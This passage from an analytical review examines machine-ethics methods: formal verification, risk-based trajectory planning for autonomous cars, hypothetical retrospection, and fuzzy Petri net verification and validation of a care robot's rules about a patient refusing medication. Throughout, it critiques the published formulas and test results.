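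*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner omits a bystander, the proof still holds, but the bystander may be hurt. The proof also does not test whether the ranking is right. If someone had entered the reversed ranks from the brake-failure listing and derived the properties from the same list, the checker would still have confirmed that the agent satisfied those properties.

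Deciding what to verify is therefore difficult. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that an ethical system is correct, and call for a more systematic way to choose the properties to verify.

### Sharing out risk on the road

In the medication case, all the harm falls on one patient, but a self-driving car also has to distribute risk among people, because a manoeuvre that protects its passengers may endanger a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each creates for every road user, and selects the path that minimises a cost function.

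Risk here is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner uses the highest value of this product along the path. Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two road users, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by 1,500 / 1,590 × 10 = 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The second formula converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, using constants estimated from American crash records. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age and gender.

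Four principles then determine the risk cost of a path. In the table, R is the risk to one road user and n is the number of road users.

| Principle | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Total risk** | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | Keep the average risk low |
| **Equality** | J_E = average difference in R over all pairs | Keep risks similar |
| **Worst case** | J_M = (largest H)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | Avoid the gravest harm, however unlikely |
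| **Responsibility** | J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 to below 1 | Give less weight to the risk of those who cause danger |

The responsibility r of a road user is higher if she breaks traffic rules, drives a heavy vehicle or had more room to avoid the collision. The combined cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight. The printed formula ends in J_B instead of J_R, which would cancel the total-risk term altogether, but the text makes clear what Geisslinger and colleagues meant.

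A second problem with the formulas is that the total-risk term is divided by the number of road users, n, but the responsibility term, J_R, is not. Together, the two terms multiply each person's risk by 1/n − r, where r is that person's responsibility. With ten road users and a responsibility of 0.2, that is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Considering only these two terms, the car would lower its cost by putting the responsible person in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues say their planner never aims to do. Dividing J_R by n as well would fix this.

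The equality term can also favour a path that is worse for one road user and no better for the others. Suppose one path gives two road users risks of 0.02 and 0.06. With equal weights, the first two terms sum to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Another path gives both a risk of 0.06, so the terms sum to 0.06 + 0 = 0.06. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the planner chooses the second. A small enough weight for equality would prevent this.

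The planner applies a maximum acceptable risk before it compares any of these costs. It sorts paths into four levels of validity and chooses only from the best level available. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds the maximum, the car stays behind her. If every path exceeds it, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. In the medication case, with a maximum of 2 and total risk as the only cost, this fallback would make the robot accept the refusal. Raising the maximum to 3 would make it try again later, so the stricter maximum would leave the patient with a higher risk of relapse.

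Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. In the accidents that occurred, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They gave all the principles equal weight, and left out responsibility because the simulated traffic followed a fixed script and did not react to the car.

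Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's own perspective. A car that passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have calculated that there is enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that. They therefore calculate the risk from both the car's perspective and that of the other road users, and average the two. In 683 scenarios, a car that minimised this average took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than one that used only its own perspective, but the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that used only the others' perspectives did worst overall, because it put itself in so much danger.

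Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a similar measure of risk to train a car by trial and error. The car learns to maximise its driving performance while keeping its expected total risk over time below a threshold. They report that this reduces ethical risk compared with other methods. Geisslinger and colleagues apply their threshold to each path instead, so it could rule out a very dangerous manoeuvre that Li and Okhrin's threshold would allow in an otherwise cautious drive.

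### Choices that hold up in hindsight

A decision can be right even if it turns out badly. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson based a procedure called hypothetical retrospection on this idea, and Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned it into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice because the chance was worth taking, but someone who takes the apple can't defend giving up that chance.

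The program imagines looking back from every possible outcome of every action. From each one, it generates an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for another action defeats it if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
- Did this action have a higher probability of violating that principle than the other action?

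The program then selects the action that is least likely to end in a defeated argument.

Kolker and colleagues tried this on a library system that could recommend a book to a student by using other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises her chance of passing a test from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. If that would be as bad as her passing would be good, the recommendation has the higher expected value, at 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. If it would be five times as bad, the value falls to 0.29, and the program stays silent because silence has a value of 0.30. The program also stays silent if an absolute ban on misusing data is added to its original aim of helping her pass, because every argument for the recommendation then fails, while silence is still defensible in the 30% of cases where she passes anyway.

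Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the method to sequences of actions. Their "multi-moral Markov decision process" specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, a time limit, a set of moral theories and a ranking of those theories, in which ties are possible. The score to minimise is the non-acceptability of a plan π:

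N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on the argument from h)

Here h is one possible course of events under the plan, and P(h) is its probability. An attack from a lower-ranked theory doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan.

The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. When Hal's life and Carla's have equal rank, the program selects stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. An absolute theory against stealing raises this score to 0.237 without changing the decision. The increase of 0.128 matches the chance that Hal actually steals something, since he must first survive the journey (0.4), avoid arrest (0.8) and survive the search (0.4). If Carla's life ranks first, the program selects staying at home.

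That match suggests the program counts each theory once per outcome. The printed formula instead counts every attacking argument, so a designer could raise a plan's score without any moral reason by describing the same alternatives in finer detail.

In the medication case, the robot's choice depends on how it ranks two principles, avoiding relapse and avoiding pressure, each counted once per outcome. If they have equal rank, accepting has a non-acceptability of 0.05, trying later 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and trying now 0.30, so the robot accepts. If avoiding relapse ranks first, trying now has a non-acceptability of 0, so the robot asks again immediately. Severity doesn't affect either result, because these principles depend only on whether a harm occurs. A theory based on expected harm would include severity.

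Kolker and colleagues' program took less than a tenth of a second on the insulin case. However, they expect its running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and they recommend the current version for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these models except ETHAN, which needs only a list of possible violations, depend on predictions that may be hard to get. In the medication table, accepting the refusal has the lowest expected harm if the chance of a relapse is 5%. At 6%, its expected harm is 4.8, and trying later becomes the better choice. A hospital would need records of about 7,300 comparable refusals to estimate a rate of 5% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence.

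Even the driving models, which have plenty of traffic data, use substitutes for some of the predictions they need. Li and Okhrin predict where other vehicles will go with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists they add random noise to the recorded future paths, which would not be available to a real car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements, because models that predict this are still at an early stage.

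Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi accept in *ff4ERA* that models like Kolker's handle chance well, but warn that somebody must carefully design the rewards or penalties that represent moral preferences. They also argue that reliable data may be scarce or missing, especially for new applications, so expert judgement is needed instead. This argument is strong for the pressure column, since hospitals don't record how often patients feel pushed, but weaker for relapses, which a hospital could count.

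Fuzzy rules also require predictions. An expert who writes "if the risk is high, try again now" must believe that trying again is likely to help. The rule depends on this belief but includes no figure that anyone could compare with patient outcomes.

Experts can also state probabilities in words. The 2023 program by Kolker and colleagues takes phrases from a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports, on which "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5. If a doctor used that phrase for a relapse after a missed dose, the expected harm of accepting would be between 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 and 0.12 × 80 = 9.6, so accepting could be the best or the worst of the three actions.

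A designer could combine the two approaches by running the fuzzy rules once for each action. *ff4ERA* already uses the robot's insistence as an input, so the robot could calculate each action's risk to autonomy from how insistent it would have to be. The rules for physical harm would need a similar input, such as how long the action would delay the dose. The robot could then compare its options without probabilities, though the results would depend on the experts' rules.

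The robot could also try to find out more before it decides. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers and, if she does, let her smoke. None of the three actions in the 2025 medication model lets the robot ask the patient why she refused.

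## Checking the rules for structural errors

Before a hospital tests the care robot's rules on real cases, it can check that the rules fit together. Software engineers call this verification, as opposed to validation. Luckcuck (2021) repeats an informal version of the distinction in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*: verification answers "Am I building the product right?", and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" For ethical rules, verification means looking for structural errors, which are faults in how the rules connect, regardless of their content.

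In their 2025 paper, Dyoub and Lisi look for four structural errors: incompleteness, inconsistency, circularity and redundancy. They rely on older work on expert systems. They take the procedure for preparing the rules from *Fuzzy rule base systems verification using high-level Petri nets* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2003), and the graph in which they look for errors from *New approach to verify rule-based systems using Petri nets* (He, Chu, Yang and colleagues, 1999). Scarpelli and Gomide had already used Petri nets to find contradictions among fuzzy rules in *A high-level net approach for discovering potential inconsistencies in fuzzy knowledge bases* (1994).

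### Four ways for rules to go wrong

A rule base is incomplete if it lacks a rule it needs. One sign is a condition that nothing can ever make true. Suppose the robot should call a doctor if the patient is confused and has missed two doses. If it keeps no record of missed doses and has no rule for working them out, it will never call. Another sign is a conclusion, such as "the patient needs reassurance", that neither triggers an action nor appears in another rule.

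Inconsistent rules draw contradictory conclusions from the same facts. Here is an example with three rules:

- A competent patient who understands the danger has made an informed refusal.
- The robot accepts an informed refusal if the patient repeats it.
- The robot does not accept a repeated refusal from a competent patient who understands the danger.

Any two of these rules are compatible, so a committee could easily adopt all three without noticing the problem.

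Circular rules lead back to their own starting point. For example, if the patient distrusts the robot, it discounts her refusal. If it discounts her refusal, it insists. If it insists, it concludes that she distrusts it. A program that follows these rules may never stop. The medication case also contains a loop, since repeated visits may worsen the patient's mood and so make the robot more insistent. A check for circular rules can't find this loop because it depends partly on how the patient reacts, not only on the rules.

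A redundant rule adds nothing to the others. If the robot tries again whenever the patient is severely ill, it doesn't need another rule for patients who are severely ill and depressed. If the rules have certainty factors, however, deleting the extra rule may change the result. For example, if the general rule has a factor of 0.6 and the specific one 0.9, deleting the specific rule lowers the degree for "try again now" from 0.9 to 0.6 for a patient who fully meets both conditions.

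### From rules to a net

To search for these errors, Dyoub and Lisi turn the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a graph with two kinds of node. Places, drawn as circles, stand for propositions such as "severity is low". Transitions, drawn as bars, stand for rules. Arrows run from a rule's conditions to its transition, and from the transition to its conclusion. The formal definition has eight parts:

N = (P, T, D, I, O, f, α, γ)

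- P, T and D are the sets of places, transitions and propositions.
- I and O record the arrows into and out of each transition, with 1 for an arrow and 0 for none.
- f gives each transition a number from 0 to 1, the rule's certainty factor.
- α gives each place a number from 0 to 1, the proposition's current degree of truth.
- γ matches each place to its proposition.

After Dyoub and Lisi split every rule that contains "or", the medication case has twelve rules and therefore twelve transitions. It also has twelve places:

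| Property | Places |
|---|---|
| **Severity** | P1 low, P2 medium, P3 high |
| **Mental condition** | P4 good, P5 average, P6 bad |
| **Risk** | P7 low, P8 medium, P9 high |
| **Action** | P10 accept, P11 try again later, P12 try again now |

Suppose the patient is only mildly ill and in good mental condition. The program puts a token, which marks a true proposition, in P1 and another in P4. These are the two conditions of the first rule, so its transition, t1, can fire and put a token in P7, low risk. That enables t10, the rule from low risk to acceptance, which puts a token in P10, and the robot accepts the refusal. If both conditions are true to degree 1, "accept" gets its maximum degree of 0.64.

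A marking is a list of which places hold tokens at a given moment. With 1 for a token and 0 for none, the path just described has three markings:

100100000000 → 000000100000 → 000000000100

The reachability graph contains every marking that the net can reach, with an arrow for each firing. The graph that Dyoub and Lisi published for fEDM+ in 2026 has fifteen markings: nine starting points (one for each combination of severity and mental condition), three for the risk levels, and three for the actions. Twelve arrows connect them, one per rule.

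The graph makes some errors easy to see. If the designers had forgotten the rule for a moderately ill patient in average mental condition, her starting point would have no arrow leading out. Circular rules would appear as a loop. Dyoub and Lisi find no loops, no missing places or transitions, and no redundant rules.

### Labels for principles

The original checks do not cover the purpose of the rules. fEDM+ also labels each rule with one or more ethical principles. The rules that lead to low risk and to acceptance have the label autonomy, and those that lead to medium risk have beneficence. The rule for trying again later has autonomy and beneficence. The rules that lead to high risk and to trying again now have nonmaleficence and beneficence.

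Dyoub and Lisi use these labels to add three checks. Principle coverage requires at least one rule for every principle on the designers' list. Cross-principle consistency requires that no two rules with incompatible principles are enabled at the same time. The principle redundancy check detects rules with the same conditions, conclusion and labels.

The medication case passes all three checks, but coverage is a weak test. The case would still pass if its only rule labelled "autonomy" overrode the patient's wishes. Coverage also depends on the list of principles, which omits justice, the fourth principle of biomedical ethics, so the check doesn't require a rule about it.

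For the consistency check, Dyoub and Lisi name autonomy and nonmaleficence as an incompatible pair, inspect the graph, and report that no marking enables both a rule for autonomy and a rule for nonmaleficence with incompatible conclusions. But no marking in their graph enables two rules of any kind, so the check would have passed with any labels. Every starting point has exactly one term for severity and one for mental condition, so it enables exactly one rule. Each risk level also enables one rule, and the actions enable none.

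### A patient between two terms

Real inputs to a fuzzy model are often less tidy. The fEDM+ paper prints no membership functions, but those in *ff4ERA* can stand in for them. A severity of 6 is then medium to degree 0.5 and high to degree 0.2, and a mental condition of 5 is average to degree 1. Two chains of rules apply:

- Medium severity and average mental condition: 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 for medium risk, then 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 for "try again later".
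- High severity and average mental condition: 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 for high risk, then 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 for "try again now".

Dyoub and Lisi define a rule as enabled if all its conditions have a nonzero degree of truth, so this patient's case enables both the rule for trying later, which is associated with autonomy, and the rule for trying now, which is associated with nonmaleficence. The two actions exclude each other, so this is a cross-principle conflict, which the check should find.

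Two risk rules can conflict even though firing a rule in the published graph also removes the tokens from its conditions. Whichever rule fires first would use up the token for "average", and the other could no longer fire. But this represents the robot's reasoning poorly, since the patient's mental condition is still average after a rule has used it. The conflict can also arise before any rule fires. If severity is 4 and mental condition is 10, severity is low to degree 0.25 and medium to degree 0.5, while mental condition is fully bad. This enables both a low-risk rule labelled "autonomy" and a high-risk rule labelled "nonmaleficence". "Accept" gets 0.16, "try again now" gets 0.405, and the compromise of trying later gets nothing.

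Such cases are common. With the *ff4ERA* functions, a rating can be low, medium, high, both low and medium, or both medium and high, so two ratings give 25 combinations. In seven of these, a rule labelled "autonomy" and one labelled "nonmaleficence" are enabled together and support different actions. Even if firing removes tokens, four of the seven still have an incompatible pair. A graph with 25 starting points instead of nine would have revealed these conflicts.

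Dyoub and Lisi's sample run for the revised model probably contains the same conflict. The run's risk level is 63.1%, which is medium to degree 0.48 and high to degree 0.26 on the *ff4ERA* scale.

The problem arises because the graph treats propositions as either true or false. He et al. built their technique on a low-level Petri net, in which a token is either present or absent. Dyoub and Lisi write that if different states of one property, such as low and medium severity, are present at the same time, this may indicate an inconsistency. In fuzzy logic, however, a borderline patient's severity is normally both low and medium, each to some degree.

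### Error or ordinary moral conflict?

The overlap at severity 6 doesn't seem to be a mistake in the rules. A doctor could agree that the robot should come back later if the patient is moderately ill, and that it should ask again right away if she is severely ill. If her condition is between the two, there is some reason for each action. Removing the overlap would require a sharp boundary between "medium" and "high", which fuzzy sets are meant to avoid. The case is also a dilemma because autonomy and the prevention of harm favor different actions, so a model that never represented this conflict would be incomplete.

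The robot still has to act, and choosing the action with the highest degree resolves the conflict numerically. This method needs a moral justification, particularly where the robot switches directly from accepting to insisting, which happens at a severity of about 3.57 for a patient whose mental condition is fully bad. Designers could instead have the robot try later or fetch a person whenever incompatible rules both have a substantial degree.

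A conflict is harder to excuse if it remains when every input fits its term completely. The revised fEDM+ model has such conflicts. Dyoub and Lisi compared the original model with what experts expected, then added the long-term consequences of missing the medicine as a third factor. They kept the rule that low risk leads to acceptance and added a rule that serious long-term consequences lead to trying again now. A mildly ill patient in good mental condition, whose refusal could have serious long-term consequences, satisfies both rules. "Accept" gets 0.64 and "try again now" gets 0.94, so the robot asks again immediately.

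In six of the revised model's 27 combinations in which every term fits fully, rules for autonomy and nonmaleficence support different actions. It also has rules for accepting and for trying later that both apply when risk is low and long-term consequences are medium. The check would not flag this overlap because the rules are labelled autonomy and beneficence, which Dyoub and Lisi don't list as incompatible. If they listed them as incompatible, the original rule for trying later would conflict with itself, since it has both labels.

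The revised model has redundancies too. Two rules with the same labels lead from high risk to trying again now, but their certainty factors are 0.90 and 0.94. They are redundant under the definition for rules, which has no condition on certainty factors, but not under the definition for the net, which requires the factors to be equal. Dyoub and Lisi don't report repeating their structural checks on this model.

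For robot rules written in ordinary logic, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes vacuous conflicts from situational ones. Whenever a rule with a vacuous conflict applies, some rule is broken, so the conflict must be resolved. A situational conflict arises only in some circumstances and needs attention. The revised model's conflict is situational, because accepting at low risk causes no problem when the long-term consequences are minor. The designers could keep both rules and state which one takes precedence when they conflict.

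### What a pass establishes

The checks are useful for the original medication model because they establish that every combination of fully fitting terms leads to exactly one action and that the reasoning always ends. A nurse can trace any of the nine paths by hand.

These checks do not show whether the robot's action is right. Suppose someone swapped two conclusions, so that the robot accepted the refusal at high risk and asked again immediately at low risk. It would then leave the sickest patients alone and keep asking those who were barely ill. The reachability graph would still have the same fifteen markings and twelve arrows, with no loops, gaps or duplicates, and the principle checks would also pass.

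Luckcuck notes that formal verification, like good testing, requires careful thought about how abstractly to represent a system and which properties to check. Both choices mattered in the medication case. Representing severity as one term at a time hid the conflicts between principles, and none of the chosen properties concerned the match between risk and action. If a designer added such a property, for example that a higher risk never leads to a less urgent response, the swapped model would fail.

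### Larger models and automatic checks

Dyoub and Lisi warn that the rule base may grow combinatorially as designers add factors. The number of starting points in the graph grows in the same way. With three terms per factor, it is 3ⁿ for n factors if each rating fits one term, and 5ⁿ if it can also fall between neighbouring terms:

| Factors | One term per rating | Overlaps included |
|---|---|---|
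| **2** | 9 | 25 |
| **3** | 27 | 125 |
| **5** | 243 | 3,125 |
| **10** | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

The number of rules can grow more slowly than the number of combinations. The revised model covers its 27 combinations with 17 rules, because long-term consequences affect only the choice of action, not the risk level. Merging rules also reduces their number, but it can change the results. In the original model, three rules assign low risk to low severity, one for each category of mental condition. Replacing them with a single rule that ignores mental condition would change the result for a patient with fully low severity and a mental condition of 4, which is good to degree 0.25 and average to degree 0.5. The three rules give low risk a degree of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, while the single rule would give it 0.80.

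A person can read a graph with fifteen markings but not one with thousands. Dyoub and Lisi were looking into existing tools for fuzzy Petri nets in 2025, and automating the checks was still future work in 2026. The drawing of their revised model has 17 transitions, but the written specification lists only six certainty factors, which also appear in the 2025 paper. A program that read the specification would have stopped at the missing factors. The two versions also number the places differently, so place 10 is low risk in one and "accept" in the other.

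Software can already check rules that don't involve degrees of truth. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool for checking social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. The user writes the rules and selects a property to check: vacuous conflict, situational conflict, redundancy, insufficiency or excessive restriction. The tool translates the rules into logic, runs a solver, and highlights the cause of any problem. Its developers tried it out in a preliminary study with eight stakeholders.

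*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves that a solver can perform two of these checks. To test whether a rule is redundant, the solver looks for a course of events that breaks it but obeys all the other rules. If there is none, the rule adds nothing. To test for a vacuous conflict, the solver looks for a course of events that triggers the rule and obeys the whole set. If there is none, the rule can't apply without a violation.

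The insufficiency check could also find a gap that the Petri net leaves open. A set of rules is insufficient if it permits behaviour that someone has listed as a concern. For example, a hospital could list "the robot asks a competent patient ten times in one day". The medication rules don't limit the number of attempts, so the tool should report them as insufficient once someone has translated them into its language.

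## Testing decisions against what different people expect

A set of rules can pass every structural check and still make the robot do things that no doctor or patient would want. To find such errors, someone has to write down what the robot should do and compare the model with this standard, which Dyoub and Lisi call a referent. Domain experts supply the referent's content, and it uses the same notation as the model so that a reader can compare the two item by item.

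Liu, Yang and Shi (2008) developed the method in *Verification and validation of fuzzy rules-based human behavior models* for simulated people in military exercises. Observers can check whether a simulated soldier is realistic by comparing its behavior with that of real soldiers. But a referent for the care robot records what somebody thinks the robot ought to do, so the referent itself may be wrong.

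### A missing factor and two test cases

The 2025 version of the medication case has one referent. Its risk rules are the same as the model's, including the certainty factors. Its decision rules use a third factor, the long-term consequences of going without the medicine:

- High risk → try again now (0.95)
- Low risk and minor long-term consequences → accept (0.70)
- Medium risk, or low risk with medium or serious long-term consequences → try again later (0.80)

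Static validation compares the contents of the model and the referent without running either. Dyoub and Lisi list the factors, risk levels, actions and rules in the model's Petri net and look for anything in the referent that the net lacks. They find that it omits long-term consequences and the rule for trying again later, which depends on them, and they add both. The original model accepts a mildly ill patient's refusal even when it could do serious damage over the years. With the additions, the robot follows the referent's rules and comes back later.

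The comparison could not test the risk rules, because the referent repeats them word for word. A doctor who wrote risk rules without seeing the model's might well have written some of them differently.

Dynamic validation runs the revised model on test cases for which the expert has set a minimum result. In one case, where severity is high to degree 0.9 and mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the degree of "high risk" must exceed 0.70. The model gives 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, so it passes.

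In the other case, severity is medium to degree 0.9, mental condition is good to degree 0.8 and long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The degree of "try again later" must exceed 0.70. Dyoub and Lisi get 0.64 and conclude that the model contains semantic errors. But 0.64 is essentially the degree of "low risk", 0.8 × 0.80. The decision rule has a certainty factor of its own, also 0.80, which their calculation leaves out:

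min(0.64, 0.8) × 0.80 = 0.51

The model therefore fails by a wider margin than they report, and it would fail for any patient. Even if every condition were completely true, the two factors would limit the result to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The referent has the same two factors, so the expert's rules also fail the expert's test. The error is in the referent rather than the model, because the referent's required minimum is higher than its rules can produce.

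### Explaining a decision by its principles

In fEDM+, the labels that link rules to ethical principles also serve to explain the robot's decisions. Once the robot has selected an action, the program finds the rules that led to it and calculates a contribution score for each principle:

Score(p, a) = Σ μ_r × CF_r

The sum covers every rule r that led to action a and has principle p among its labels. μ_r is the degree to which the rule's conditions are true, and CF_r is its certainty factor.

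Take the borderline patient from the previous section, with a severity of 6 and a mental condition of 5. Her severity is medium to degree 0.5 and her mental condition is fully average, and the robot decides to try again later. Two rules led to this decision:

| Rule | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium severity, average condition → medium risk** | 0 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0 |
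| **Medium risk → try again later** | 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 | 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 | 0 |
| **Score** | 0.245 | 0.595 | 0 |

A nurse could tell from this that the robot is coming back mainly for the patient's good and partly to respect the patient's autonomy. If the nurse disagrees, she can see which rules to dispute.

However, the labels play no part in choosing the action. If the designers removed the label "autonomy" from the rule for trying again later, autonomy's score would fall to 0, but the robot would still come back. The scores measure how the designers classified the rules that fired. This is useful to know, but it doesn't quantify how much each principle influenced the outcome, as Dyoub and Lisi write that the scores do.

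The classification can also give different results, because Dyoub and Lisi define the labelling for all rules in one place and for decision rules alone in another. If only decision rules count, autonomy and beneficence tie at 0.245 for this patient, so the robot's return no longer counts as "mainly" for her own good.

A more serious problem is that the scores can't be negative. When the robot asks again immediately, autonomy scores 0, just as it would if the decision had nothing to do with autonomy. A patient who complains that the robot won't leave her alone probably wants to know whether anyone considered her right to refuse, and she can't learn that from the scores.

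### An advocate, a clinician and an ethics board

Using a single referent means assuming that the people concerned agree. For fEDM+, Dyoub and Lisi built three, representing a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Each has rules, a ranking of the principles, a list of acceptable actions at each risk level and a tolerance. The model's similarity to a referent, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1, must be at least 1 minus that referent's tolerance.

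| | Patient advocate | Clinician | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First priority** | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
| **Second priority** | Beneficence | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence |
| **Third priority** | Nonmaleficence | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| **Accept** | Below 50% risk | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| **Try again later** | 50% to 80% | 50% to below 60% | 50% to 70% |
| **Try again now** | Above 80% | 60% and above | Above 70% |
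| **Required similarity** | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The three disagree only when the risk is between 60% and 80%. Above 80%, even the patient advocate wants the robot to ask again at once. None of the three thinks a competent adult's refusal is final regardless of the risk, although the dilemma depends on taking that view seriously.

The thresholds are also sharp, and the risk levels are hardly precise enough for them. In the *ff4ERA* example, the physical-harm risk is 78% as published but 82.5% when recomputed. The patient advocate would want the robot to wait if the risk is 78%, but to ask again immediately if it is 82.5%.

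The static comparison again shows that the model lacks long-term consequences, and also that it lacks nine rules from the three referents. Dyoub and Lisi revise the model to fill these gaps. One of the nine is the clinician's rule that a mildly ill patient in a bad mental state is at medium risk. The original model rated her risk as low and accepted her refusal, but the revised model rates it as medium, which favours trying again later. The advocate and the board have no rule for such a patient, so the clinician's opinion enters the model without any discussion of whether they share it.

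Gaps like this are common in the referents. The board's risk rules, for example, cover only three of the nine combinations of severity and mental condition. Because a referent is also a rule base, it would make sense to run the structural checks on it before using it to judge another rule base.

### The patient at 63.1% risk

In the sample run, the patient's risk is 63.1% and the robot tries again now. Dyoub and Lisi compare this result with each referent using an action similarity score:

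S = Σ μ_S(a) × μ_R(a) / max(highest μ_S, highest μ_R)

Here μ_S(a) is the degree the model gives to action a, and μ_R(a) is its degree in the referent, typically 1 for the expected action and 0 for the others. With those values, the denominator is 1 and the score is the degree the model gives to the expected action.

| Referent | Expected action | Similarity | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient advocate** | Try again later | 0.49 | 0.75 |
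| **Clinician** | Try again now | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| **Ethics board** | Try again later | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The decision fails all three comparisons, even the one with the clinician, who wanted this action. 0.81 and 0.49 are 0.90 × 0.90 and 0.70 × 0.70, the highest degrees that the original rules allow for these two actions. Under those rules, the robot's confidence could never be high enough for the clinician, however ill the patient was.

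"Accept" has the same problem. Its highest possible degree is 0.64 under the original rules and 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70 under the revised ones, both below all three requirements. The case of a patient with a trivial illness, whose refusal everyone would accept, therefore fails every comparison too.

The score mixes up what the robot does with how confident the model is. It also isn't scaled properly. A score of 1 is supposed to mean a perfect match, but a referent with exactly the model's own degrees for this patient would score at least (0.81² + 0.49²) / 0.81 = 1.11.

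fEDM+ has a second requirement, that the principles' contribution scores follow the referent's ranking. Three principles make three pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order reduces the result to 0.67, less than any of the referents requires. The order must therefore match completely. But when the robot accepts a refusal at low risk, only autonomy scores above 0. The clinician and the board also want the robot to accept in that situation, yet both rank autonomy last, so the decision fails their ranking tests. People can quite reasonably put autonomy first when little is at stake and health first when a life is in danger, and a fixed ranking has no way to express this.

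Each referent also includes two test cases like those of 2025. The table shows results recomputed from the revised model's certainty factors. Where several rules support the same action, it gives the highest result.

| Referent | Given | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient advocate** | Severity medium 0.95, mental condition bad 0.90 | High risk above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| **Patient advocate** | Severity low 0.90, mental condition good 0.80, consequences minor 0.85 | Accept above 0.70 | 0.56 |
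| **Clinician** | Severity high 0.85, mental condition average 0.80 | High risk above 0.70 | 0.72 |
| **Clinician** | Risk medium 0.80, consequences medium 0.85 | Try later above 0.70 | 0.62 |
| **Ethics board** | Risk high 0.85 | Try now above 0.75 | 0.80 |
| **Ethics board** | Consequences serious 0.80 | Try now above 0.75 | 0.752 |

The model passes four tests and fails two. In both failed tests, the robot should accept the patient's refusal or wait. The experts' certainty factors are lower for the rules for these responses than for the rules about high risk, so the model is less likely to reach the required degree in these cases.

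### Raising a certainty factor to pass a test

Dyoub and Lisi propose raising two certainty factors to improve the similarities at 63.1% risk. The factor for the rule from high risk to trying again now would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and the factor for the rule from medium risk to trying again later would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. As an alternative to the second change, they suggest adding a new rule for medium risk with a factor of 0.90.

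"Try again now" then gets 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 under the model's inference rule, which is just enough to satisfy the clinician. "Try again later" gets 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, which is still too low for the advocate and the board. Even raising the 0.90 factor to 1 would only bring the result to 0.70. To satisfy them, the designers would also have to raise the factor of the rule for concluding that the risk is medium, which is a medical judgement.

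Suppose they did this until "try again later" reached 0.80. All three similarity scores would then be high enough. But the robot would still try again now, because 0.855 is higher than 0.80, and the test would record two of the three stakeholders as agreeing with an action they reject. A simpler test of only whether the robot's chosen action is on the stakeholder's list would avoid this.

The remedy also changes what a certainty factor means. The factor is supposed to express how far experts trust a rule, but the designers raised it only because 0.90 was too low to pass. Nobody had learned anything new about patients at high risk. Adjusting a factor this way is acceptable, but a hospital should not then read the number as an expert's opinion. The designers also need new cases to test whether the model is right, because they adjusted it to pass this one.

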